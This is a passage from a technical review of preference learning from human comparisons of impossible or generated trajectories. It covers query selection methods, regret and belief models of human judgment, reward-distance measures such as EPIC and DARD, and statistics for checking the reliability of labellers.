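| Information gain | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Volume removal rates the two queries equally, because the algorithm cannot predict the answer to either. Information gain favours Query B.

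Bıyık and colleagues combined such questions with demonstrations and tested the resulting system in two user studies with a physical robot arm. They report that users preferred their approach and that it learned reward functions more efficiently than the alternatives. The robot's dynamics were known, so the trajectories were hypothetical but feasible.

A question counts as "easy" here whenever the returns are far apart, because the algorithm calculates the passenger's uncertainty from a formula for human choice, such as Bradley-Terry. Even a question about a blurred video, or about a patient whose lactate returns to normal within ten minutes, can count as easy if the reward model predicts a large gap. Bıyık and colleagues allow a separate penalty for each question, which could reflect how long it takes to answer or how hard it is to interpret, and they stop asking when the best remaining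 question's penalty exceeds its value. Somebody would have to measure that penalty for impossible trajectories before the algorithm could use it.

### Inventing the surroundings as well

A single environment limits which questions are possible. If a delivery robot's neighbourhood has no gravel paths, a customer's choice between two local routes can't show whether they mind gravel. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) presents CRED, a method that changes the environment as well as the trajectories.

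CRED models the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as the distance covered on each type of surface. It samples several sets of weights that fit the answers so far and keeps those that differ most. It finds the best route for each set, then calculates the information gain for every pair of routes. An outer search repeats this process in different imagined environments and returns the most informative pair it finds. The word "counterfactual" in the title refers to the weights, since the method computes what the robot would do if a certain set were the true one. The routes are not counterfactual trajectories in the strict sense, because no recorded episode is involved.

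The 2025 experiments used ten simulated users. On a grid with four types of terrain, CRED's policies earned on average 0.7% less than the best possible reward in new environments, compared with 4.4% less for the next best method. On street maps, the figures were 0.01% and 0.33%. CRED learned faster, but the other methods eventually performed almost as well.

*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) added a study with 25 people recruited on a university campus. Each person answered six queries per task with each of three methods. In one task, a robot arm carried a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, and in the other, a delivery robot chose a route. CRED varied the positions of the objects on the table and the surfaces of the roads. Participants saw the trajectories as arrows drawn over the scene.

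The researchers measured the correlation between the learned rewards and a reference reward function. In the table task, the median was 0.97 for CRED, against 0.75 for randomly generated trajectories in random environments and 0.51 for a method based on the single best current estimate of the reward. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. All of these differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also rated CRED's questions as easier, with a median of 6 out of 7, against 4.5 for the random trajectories and 5 for the single-estimate method.

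This is evidence that people can answer questions about invented scenes when the scenes are simple and the movements possible. It is little evidence about whether the answers express what people want, because the participants had been told to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt. Tung and colleagues gave these instructions so that they could compare the answers with a correct one. The reference function was also more detailed than the instructions. For example, it penalized a stretch of asphalt two and a half times as heavily as the same stretch of grass.

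### What a simulated labeller leaves out

The same 2026 study shows that a ranking of methods based on simulated labellers may not hold for people. In the delivery task, the random trajectories were the only alternative that matched CRED when programs gave the answers, but they did clearly worse when people answered. Tung and colleagues note that these trajectories did not have to reach the destination, which made them more varied but harder for people to interpret. The two comparisons were not identical, since people answered only six queries per task and the simulations ran for longer.

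Simulated labellers are still useful for a first test. They show whether a method chooses informative questions when the answers follow the assumed formula, and a method that fails even then is unlikely to do better with people. The size of the gain also indicates how much less informative the answers could be before the gain disappeared. In the sepsis simulator, Sim-OPRL needed 225 answers instead of 642, so it would keep its advantage as long as an answer about a generated course provided more than about 35% as much information as an answer about a recorded one. In the grid, maze and robot tasks, the threshold is 70 to 77%. This calculation applies only if people's additional errors are random. If impossible trajectories bias their answers in one direction, collecting more answers will make the algorithm more confident in the wrong reward function.

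The known reward in the sepsis experiment also depended only on survival, which made it much simpler than a physician's judgment. If the patient with septic shock survived under both Course 1 and Course 2, the program would have no basis for choosing between the two amounts of fluid.

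## What a person is judging when a trajectory is impossible

Before choosing between two clips, a person has to decide what the question means. If a car in one clip passes through a brick wall and arrives early, the person might be judging the early arrival, the driver heading for a wall, or a fault in the video.

### The argument that answers carry over

The case for asking such questions anyway rests on three premises:

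1. What people value lies in the states shown.
2. They can recognize those states.
3. They can ignore how the trajectory reached them.

If all three are true, the algorithm can learn from an answer about an impossible trajectory how good the trajectory's states are, and those states are just as good when a feasible trajectory reaches them. ReQueST's query about a jump across the square relied on this.

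The first premise is wrong when people care about the change from one state to the next. For example, a car might be doing 100 km/h in one frame and standing still in the next, a thirtieth of a second later. Both states are harmless, but the stop would subject the passengers to about 85 times the force of gravity. The best reply is to add information to the state, such as whether the passengers are hurt. A designer can always define the state this way, but the labeller would then see the words "passengers unhurt" beside a stop that should have killed them, and would have to decide which to believe. The premise is safest in tasks like crossing the square, where only the agent's position matters.

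The second premise is doubtful because people use the past to work out what state they are looking at. A physician who attributes the ten-minute fall in lactate to a mixed-up sample is judging a patient whose lactate she doesn't know, but the algorithm records her judgment as if it were about a patient with normal lactate. Researchers could tell her to treat every reading as accurate, or show her the last state without the history. She would then presumably picture a patient who reached that level in the usual way, as a real policy's patients would. This works only if she can judge the patient from the remaining readings. People may be unable to tell what state a car halfway through a wall is in, whatever the researchers do, but no policy will ever reach that state.

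The third premise requires labellers to ignore the route, which is hard when the route is the most striking thing on the screen. Two clips may end with a car in the same parking space, even though the car drove there normally in one and passed through a wall in the other. A labeller who cares only about where the car ends up should call them equal, but many people probably wouldn't. ReQueST partly addresses this problem because its labeller marks each state separately and can give the wall a bad label without affecting the label for the parking space. A labeller who compares two whole trajectories gives a single answer, so they cannot object to one step and approve of the rest. Telling labellers to disregard glitches might help, but only a study with people can show whether it does.

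### Four ways to read the question

A labeller who does not set the impossible step aside has to make something of it. She can score what is shown as if it had happened, predict what would really follow from the same actions, judge the skill of the agent, or mark down whatever looks wrong. Three invented pairs of clips show how these readings differ:

- **Wall.** In the impossible clip, a car drives through a brick wall undamaged and reaches its destination. In the ordinary clip, it drives round the wall and arrives ten seconds later.
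- **Parking.** In the impossible clip, an ordinary car slides sideways into a tight space. In the ordinary clip, it parks in three slow moves.
- **Traffic light.** In the impossible clip, a car stops at a red light and is a burnt-out wreck one frame later, for no visible reason. In the ordinary clip, it runs the red light at an empty junction.

| Reading | Preferred clip: wall | Preferred clip: parking | Preferred clip: traffic light |
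|---|---|---|---|
| Score what is shown | Impossible | Impossible | Ordinary |
| Predict what would really follow | Ordinary | Ordinary | Impossible |
| Judge the agent's skill | Ordinary | Impossible | Impossible |
| Mark down what looks wrong | Ordinary | Ordinary | Ordinary |

At the traffic light, a labeller who predicts what would really follow prefers the impossible clip because a real car would have waited there, while one who judges skill prefers it because the driver was right to stop.

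No two rows match, so these three answers would identify a labeller's reading if the labeller sticks to one. A single answer would not identify it, because on the wall pair three of the four readings favour the ordinary clip, each for a different reason. People may also switch readings from one question to the next, which an algorithm would treat as random error.

Only the first reading fits the Bradley-Terry formula as most algorithms use it, which compares the summed rewards of the two clips. There is no standard model of people marking a clip down because something looks wrong, and the algorithm would attribute the low mark to the states and actions in the clip. Researchers have proposed models for judgments of skill, and a small example shows what those models predict about an impossible step.

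### A jump in a corridor

An agent stands in a corridor five steps from its goal, and each step gives a reward of −1. In one clip, it takes an ordinary step and ends four steps from the goal. In the other, it takes a single step but lands one step from the goal, which the rules do not allow. Both clips have a summed reward of −1, so the usual formula predicts that people will choose each clip equally often.

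Knox and colleagues propose replacing the summed reward with *regret*, which measures how far a decision falls short of the best one available. Write V(s) for the highest return an agent can still collect from state s. In the corridor, V is minus the number of steps left. In a world without chance, a step from s to s′ with reward r has

regret = V(s) − (r + V(s′))

| | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
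| Ordinary step | −1 | −5 − (−1 − 4) = 0 |
| Jump | −1 | −5 − (−1 − 1) = −3 |

In the regret model, the probability of choosing a clip is the logistic function σ of the other clip's regret minus its own. The model predicts that people choose the jump with probability σ(3), or about 95%.

A regret of −3 means that the agent did better than the best possible decision. In a world without chance, no feasible step can achieve this, because V(s) is the highest r + V(s′) of any step available from s. Where chance plays a part, a feasible step can also have negative regret. For example, someone who wins the lottery ends up better off than someone who sensibly didn't buy a ticket. In medicine, therefore, negative regret doesn't show that a course was impossible, because the patient may just have been lucky.

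For worlds with chance, Knox and colleagues use a second formula for regret, V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and making the best decisions afterwards. This measures the quality of the decision regardless of luck, so buying the ticket is a mistake even if it wins. In a world without chance, the two formulas give the same regret for every feasible step, but not for the jump. If the agent's action was an ordinary step forward, Q is −5 and the regret is 0, so the second formula again predicts an even split. Which formula describes a labeller depends on whether they credit the agent with the jump (the first) or look only at what it tried to do (the second).

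The evidence that people judge by regret comes from the delivery-van study by Knox and colleagues, in which every trajectory was feasible. The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and taught them the delivery game. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost 1 or 2 for each move, depending on the road surface. The instructions described the points as dollars. Participants drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers designed the game so that bad moves were easy to spot but the best move often wasn't.

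The regret model gave the participants' answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for summed reward and 50% for a coin toss. (These are geometric means, calculated from the average penalties the paper reports.) The advantage is modest, but a second analysis supports it. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's prospects more. They were evidently considering more than the rewards inside the clip, which makes it less likely that they would judge a jump by its summed reward alone.

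### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret compares the agent with a perfect decision-maker, but a labeller may have a less capable one in mind. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. If the short road gains 10 points by saving time and a fall loses 1,000, the short road is better only when the chance of a fall is below 1%. Two people with the same values will therefore disagree about which road is better if one thinks the chance is below 1% and the other thinks it is above.

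Their belief-based model keeps the structure of the regret model but calculates V and Q for the policy the labeller imagines the agent following, which need not be the best one. To test whether such beliefs affect people's answers, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 participants online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one car was faster and the other more cautious.

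After attention checks and some random removals to equalize the groups, 46 people remained in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group without a video did not differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence, so it provides little evidence about how beliefs affect hesitant answers.

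An impossible clip might work like one of these videos. Someone who watches a car slide sideways into a parking space may conclude that the car has unusual wheels, and then judge later clips of ordinary parking by a higher standard. Someone who watches it turn into a wreck may become more cautious about everything it does. If so, impossible queries would affect answers to feasible ones. Dandekar and colleagues did not test this, since none of their clips broke the simulator's rules.

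They did estimate how much a labeller's wrong beliefs harm the trained policy, using a program as the labeller. An agent crossed a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that each subtracted 200. When the agent never moved at random, the trained policy averaged 7.9 points if the labeller assumed this and 3.5 if it assumed that half the moves were random. When half the moves really were random, the policy averaged −7.4 points with the correct assumption and −8.5 if the labeller assumed that none were. But when 10% of moves were random, the policy did better if the labeller assumed that none were (3.1 points, against 1.5 with the correct assumption).

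A labeller who predicts what would really follow relies on a different belief, one about how the world works. Dandekar and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that jointly estimates a person's reward function and their beliefs about the dynamics. Such a method could in principle correct for a physician's assumptions about what a treatment does, but researchers would first have to know that she was predicting what would follow rather than scoring what she saw.

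### Steering people towards one reading

Researchers could also try to settle how people will interpret the question before asking it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025, revised 2026), tested three ways of doing so with versions of the delivery game. They displayed each path's summed reward or regret next to it, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the wording of the question. Each experiment included a control group that did not receive the intervention.

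| Change | People per group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed with each path | 39 to 43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Significant | None |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Significant | Slight, not significant |

Displaying the numbers requires a known reward function, so it is only a proof of concept. Training worked well in the game people had practised, but the group trained on regret did not apply it in a second game with a spaceship and new rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning new rules tired the participants out. The control group's preferences were also already closer to regret than to summed reward, which left less room for training to have an effect.

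The wording experiment is the easiest to copy. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage summed reward, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and to encourage regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question corresponds roughly to scoring what is shown, and the third to judging the agent's skill. A physician comparing two courses of septic shock might well answer these two questions differently, because a patient can recover after a poor decision.

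A further experiment added tunnels that carried the van to another tunnel at random. Participants had learned the tunnels as a rule of the game, so these steps were feasible even though they looked like the corridor jump. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up. The answers moved significantly towards the version of regret that ignores luck, but not towards the model that counts both. People can therefore interpret even a carefully chosen question differently from how the researchers intended.

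Answers that fit the formula better did not always lead to a better reward function either. After training in summed reward, people followed that model closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers did worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that summed-reward comparisons leave out, such as whether a constant has been added to every reward. The researchers had taught all participants the rewards, so the experiments show that people can apply values they are given in a chosen way. A physician brings her own values, and nobody can check her answers against a known set of rewards.

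### When rewards on impossible steps matter

An agent never takes an impossible step, so the reward model's score for one may seem irrelevant. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show formally that a reward function can take any value on impossible steps without changing how good any action is, because a policy's expected return averages only over next states that the dynamics allow.

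That holds as long as the dynamics stay the same. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, so nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice. A step that is impossible in training may also become possible later. For example, draining an abscess becomes possible once a system can also recommend surgery.

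Gleave and colleagues therefore included impossible steps in EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two reward functions. EPIC has to ignore differences that don't affect the best policy, in particular *potential shaping*. Shaping assigns each state a number Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Along a trajectory, these additions cancel out except at the two ends. In the corridor, with Φ = V and γ = 1, the shaped reward is −1 − 4 + 5 = 0 for the ordinary step and −1 − 1 + 5 = 3 for the jump. These are the earlier regrets with their signs reversed.

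To remove shaping, EPIC replaces each reward function R with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

A is a random action, S and S′ are random states, and E is the average over many draws. The distance between two functions is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between their converted values over a sample of steps. This distance runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for opposite ones.

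EPIC draws S′ without regard to the dynamics, so the averages include steps between states that no action connects. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that a learned reward function has had no training on such steps. Its score for a home robot that teleports across a room is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the dynamics to draw the next states:

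C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

Now S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term may still combine two states that no single step connects, but those states are usually close together.

Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in a simulation where an agent crosses a space full of bouncing balls. One of their reward functions gave correct, shaped scores on feasible steps and random numbers on infeasible ones. The table shows distances from the true reward function, measured on steps from an agent acting at random.

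| Reward function | EPIC distance | DARD distance | Average return of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| True reward with shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Shaped reward, random on infeasible steps | 0.64 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Learned from direct scores | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |

The random numbers did not harm the policy, although EPIC rated that function as far from the true reward. In a second task with a robot arm, EPIC rated the function learned from comparisons as slightly closer to the true reward than the one learned from direct scores, even though the policy trained on the first earned 33 points and the policy trained on the second earned 82. DARD ranked the two functions correctly. However, DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after training, and errors in the dynamics model can make two different reward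 functions look the same. In both tasks, a program rather than people supplied the comparisons.

Scores on impossible steps can matter even if the real dynamics never change, because some methods train the policy inside a learned dynamics model. If that model wrongly lets cars pass through walls, a labeller who scores what is shown will reward the shortcut, and the policy may learn to drive at walls. A labeller who predicts what would really follow will treat the clip as a crash and score it low. Scoring what is shown is therefore more dangerous here, although it fits the formula best. Penalties for uncertain dynamics, like those in Sim-OPRL, reduce this risk where the learned models disagree.

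An answer about an impossible step can also change the scores of feasible ones. Suppose that a reward model in the corridor scores only the square where each step ends, and that people choose the jump 95% of the time because they give the agent credit for it. The fitted gap is 3, so if a step that ends four squares from the goal scores −1, a step that ends one square from the goal scores +2. In an episode of seven steps in which the agent may also stand still, the agent now scores highest by walking to the square next to the goal and waiting there, collecting 2 points each time, without reaching the goal. If people instead penalize the jump and reject it 95% of the time, the square next to the goal scores −4. Walking to the goal then scores −8 and standing still at the start scores −7, so the agent doesn't move. Under the true rewards, walking to the goal scores −5 and is the better choice.

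A reward model that takes both the old and the new state as input can avoid this, because it can assign the 3 points to the jump alone. If people also judge feasible steps by regret, such a model can learn the shaped reward, except for a constant that can't be determined by comparing trajectories of equal length. Shaping doesn't change the best policy, so the agent would still walk to the goal once the constant was right.

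## What would make such a judgment reliable

A physician who always prefers the treatment course with the smoother chart will give the same answers next week, and a colleague with the same habit will agree with her. Their answers are reliable, but they are not valid if the question was which course is better for the patient. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from true values rather than error (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026, *From Ground Truth to Measurement*). Researchers can estimate it by asking extra questions, but an impossible trajectory complicates each of the usual checks.

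### Asking the same person twice

Even a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly will sometimes change her answer. If she chooses the better trajectory with probability p each time, independently, her two answers match with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When the returns differ by 1, p is 73% and the answers match 61% of the time. When they differ by 3, the answers match 91% of the time. So a mismatch on a close pair doesn't indicate confusion. A fair test compares impossible pairs with feasible pairs whose returns are about equally close.

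In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared replies from a language model twice, three days apart, and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. "Slightly better" answers were so inconsistent when repeated that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had called one reply much better. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023), 16 people labelled 50 items in each of four language tasks, then relabelled them two weeks later, and the labels matched 74% of the time. Earlier labellers had disagreed about all of these items, so the figure for typical items may be higher.

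Sometimes people have no preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

A high match between repeated answers can also mislead, because labellers may remember their first answer, and a car driving through a wall is easy to remember. A longer interval between the two answers helps, as does changing an irrelevant detail such as the car's colour. Researchers should also swap the left and right clips, because someone who always picks the left one would otherwise give the same answer both times.

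### Agreement between labellers

Two people who answer at random will agree half the time, and more often if both lean towards the same kind of answer. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 when two people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Suppose two physicians each judge 100 pairs, each containing one possible and one impossible course.

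| | B prefers the possible course | B prefers the impossible course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prefers the possible course | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| A prefers the impossible course | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 70 pairs. By chance, they would both choose the possible course in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and the impossible one in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so they would agree by chance on 62%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or 0.21.

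Kappa depends on how the researchers record the answers. If they randomize the sides and record "left" or "right", each physician picks left about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and the same answers give a kappa of 0.40. That figure includes agreement that comes from a shared preference for possible courses, which the lower kappa excludes. A study of impossible trajectories should report both figures.

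Kappa is also misleading when nearly everyone gives the same answer. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checked whether 200 pairs of test situations were properly matched. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but kappa was 0. The same would happen if almost every labeller rejected the car that drives through a wall, so studies should report the raw percentage alongside kappa.

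### Different values or confusion

Agreement can be low even when labellers are not confused. Two experienced physicians may have good reasons to disagree about Course 1 and Course 2, since the sepsis guidelines allow either. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) proposes the term "human label variation" for such disagreement and argues against discarding it as error.

Repeated questions help to tell the two apart. The table shows three groups of physicians judging one pair of courses.

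| Group | Two physicians agree | One physician repeats her answer |
|---|---|---|
| All choose Course 1 with probability 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Half choose Course 1 with probability 90%, half choose Course 2 with probability 90% | 50% | 82% |
| All guess | 50% | 50% |

The last two groups produce the same even split, so a single round of answers cannot distinguish them. An algorithm that pools the answers will fit a gap of 0 to both. This correctly reflects the lack of information in the guessing group's answers, but it hides two clear and opposite preferences in the divided group.

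A physician who repeats her answer may still consistently misunderstand the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". Such a person passes every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant. Similarly, a labeller who always predicts what would really follow an impossible step will be consistent, but will disagree with one who always scores what is shown, even if they share the same values. Researchers would have to ask labellers how they read the question.

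For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label, then later judged whether the labels and explanations made sense, including their own. Chew and colleagues analysed these data and found that errors varied more between sentence pairs than between people when an error meant a label that differed from the consensus. When they instead counted a label as wrong if its own author later rejected it, almost all of the measured variation was between people. The size of that variation is uncertain with only four labellers, but the results show how much an error rate depends on whether one assumes a single right answer.

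Attempts to sort individual items have gone less well. Abercrombie and colleagues proposed that an item is subjective if people disagree with each other but each person is consistent, and ambiguous or difficult if both agreement and consistency are low. Two researchers who classified the items by reading them often disagreed, and their final classifications did not explain the measured agreement. Comparing consistency within each person to agreement between people is therefore safer for a whole set of impossible trajectories than for any single one.

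### Consistency across three comparisons

If a labeller prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. If she chooses C over A, her choices form a *circular triad*. This could happen with impossible trajectories if she changes how she reads the question between comparisons. Suppose a car takes a shortcut through a wall in A, drives normally in B, and drives normally but more slowly in C. She might accept the shortcut and choose A over B, choose B over C because it is faster, and then choose C over A because cars cannot drive through walls.

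One such triad proves little. Someone who decides all three comparisons by coin toss will avoid a circular triad, and so pass the test, 75% of the time. A labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry formula will sometimes fail it. If A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, about 13% of her triads will be circular.

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that the formula implies *strong stochastic transitivity*, a constraint on probabilities. If A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. Checking this takes repeated answers. Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, had 220 people judge each choice four times and used a model that separates a person's true preferences from errors in reporting them.

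Ties need separate treatment. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) pooled people's comparisons of documents and found that 96% of triples were transitive when one document was strictly preferred in each pair, 75% when ties were included, and only 32% among ties alone. Small differences may add up. A passenger who cannot tell 20 mph from 22, or 22 from 24, may still prefer 20 to 24.

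### Pairs with a right answer

Health researchers often include *dominance tests* in discrete choice experiments, surveys that ask people to choose between described options. In a dominance test, one option is better in every respect. For the patient with septic shock, both courses could use the same fluids and drugs, with blood pressure and lactate recovering sooner in one.

*Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) found that 28 of 112 discrete choice surveys included a dominance test, a question in which one option is clearly worse than the other. Between 0 and 21% of participants chose the worse option. Some failures are normal, since the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 12% of people will choose the worse option when the gap between the two is 2. The paper therefore compared the number of failures with the number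 predicted by each survey's own fitted model. Fewer people failed than predicted in seven of the choice sets analysed, and more failed than predicted in two.

A single failure is thus a poor reason to exclude someone. Jonker, Roudijk and Maas found in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* that dominance tests and repeated questions were both unreliable for screening participants. A statistic based on how well all of a person's answers fit a model of their preferences did considerably better in all but one scenario.

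It is harder to establish that one trajectory is better than another in every respect when either is impossible. Tervonen and colleagues point out that people may infer things a survey does not state, such as better care from a higher price. Similarly, a physician who suspects a faulty measurement may reject the course that looks better on paper. If only one course is impossible, her "wrong" answer may reflect how she read the question rather than whether she paid attention. A cleaner test puts the same impossible step in both courses and makes one better in other ways, to check whether she can still recognize ordinary differences when something impossible is present.

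### What random error costs

Suppose a labeller gives the opposite of her real preference in a fraction ε of her answers, at random. Each answer then carries at most 1 − H(ε) bits of information, where

H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

| Fraction reversed (ε) | Most information per answer | Fewest answers that can tell 1,000 reward functions apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 bits | 19 |
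| 0.2 | 0.28 bits | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 bits | 84 |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | No number is enough |

If impossible trajectories raise a labeller's error rate ε from 0.1 to 0.3, an algorithm needs about 4.5 times as many answers. A labeller who guesses on 60% of the questions and answers the rest correctly has an error rate of 0.3, because half of the guesses are wrong on average.

The same formula converts the break-even points for Sim-OPRL, the method of Pace and colleagues, into rough error rates. If people reversed 10% of their answers about recorded trajectories, generated trajectories would lose their advantage once people's error rate on them reached about 25% in the sepsis simulator, or 14 to 16% in the grid, maze and robot tasks.

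### The value of "cannot tell"

Guessing is worse than not answering, because the algorithm cannot separate guesses from real answers. If the labeller who understands 40% of the pairs guesses on the rest, her answers carry at most 0.12 bits each. If she marks the rest "cannot tell" instead, the algorithm can leave them out, and each question yields up to 0.40 bits on average, more than three times as much.

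This gain depends on which pairs she uses the option on. If she is tired, she may choose "cannot tell" on pairs she could easily judge. To check for this, researchers can show her some of the skipped pairs again in two later sessions and require a choice each time. If she could not judge them, her answers in the two sessions should match only about half the time, provided she has no habit such as always choosing the realistic clip. If 90% matched, that would mean she had a stable way of choosing.

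A "cannot tell" option limits what the algorithm learns, even when people use it appropriately. If everyone marks every impossible trajectory "cannot tell", the remaining answers may be excellent, but the algorithm learns nothing about the states those trajectories were generated to test.

### When the errors all point the same way

Collecting more answers can make up for random error, but people's errors may be biased in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues found this in ratings of how harmful requests to a chatbot were. On a 100-point scale, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests.

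When labellers compare impossible trajectories, they are likely to be biased towards whatever looks real. Suppose the unrealistic trajectory in a pair has a return that is higher by 1, but labellers add a bonus b to the return of the realistic one. They then choose the better trajectory with probability σ(1 − b).

| Realism bonus (b) | Chance of choosing the better trajectory | Chance that two independent answers match |
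|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 61% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 61% |
| 4 | 5% | 91% |

With a bonus of 4, the labellers are wrong about 95% of the time, yet they repeat their own answers and agree with each other far more than unbiased labellers do. When the trajectories are randomly placed on the left or right, kappa for "left" and "right" answers is 0.82. The transitivity check also finds no problem, because the bonus only changes each trajectory's total and the answers still follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. These labellers also have no reason to answer "cannot tell".

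The reward model fits these answers by scoring the realistic trajectory 3 higher than the other. Twenty answers that split 19 to 1 are about 1.8 billion times more probable under that gap than under the true gap. Doubling the number of answers squares this ratio, so the extra data make the algorithm more certain of the wrong ranking.

A constant bonus cancels out when both trajectories look real or equally unreal, so comparing pairs of the same kind still shows which trajectory is better. These comparisons don't show how impossible trajectories rank against feasible ones. To estimate the bonus, researchers need mixed pairs for which they already know the true difference in quality.

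### Why validity is harder to check

Researchers can check an answer about a feasible trajectory against real decisions or outcomes. They can see whether a physician who prefers Course 1 on a screen treats real patients that way, or let a robot drive the preferred route and ask its owner whether that was what they wanted. No physician will ever treat a patient who recovers after dying, so there is no real decision or outcome to compare with a physician's answer about that trajectory. The correct answer is also unclear, because it depends on how she reads the question.

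Researchers can still check these judgments indirectly. They can teach people a reward function, as in the delivery game, and see whether they apply it to impossible clips, but this doesn't test people's own values. They can also show people the same final state twice, once after an impossible step and once after a feasible route, to see whether the route changes their judgment. This second check works only for states that a feasible route can reach.

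The check closest to the algorithm's purpose is to fit a reward model to a person's answers about impossible trajectories and use it to predict her answers about feasible ones. Accurate predictions would show that her answers about impossible trajectories contain information a real policy could use, but not that either set of answers is valid, because the physician who always prefers the smoother chart would also pass.

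## What studies with non-experts have found

Several research teams have asked people without professional training in a task to judge images or clips that a program generated. Most teams then measured how well the trained program performed, which is little evidence of how reliable the judgments were.

### Handwritten digits between two classes

A learning algorithm makes a *membership query* when it constructs an input and asks for the label. Baum and Lang reported in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* that a method based on such queries could learn complicated functions in empirical tests. In 1992 they ran an early trial of the approach with people, using still images of handwritten digits.

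The method finds the boundary between two classes by binary search. For example, the search might start with an image of a 5 and an image of a 7. A person labels a blend halfway between them, and the search continues in the half where the label changes. Ten answers locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. The blends get harder to label as they approach the boundary, and one wrong answer permanently sends the search into the wrong half.

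*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a typical question in the trial as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, and reports that people answered very inconsistently. In a passage quoted in *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015), the researchers explain that typing a label for each flashed image seemed likely to cause errors. Participants instead scanned through the images with a mouse and clicked on one that seemed "right at the edge of recognizability".

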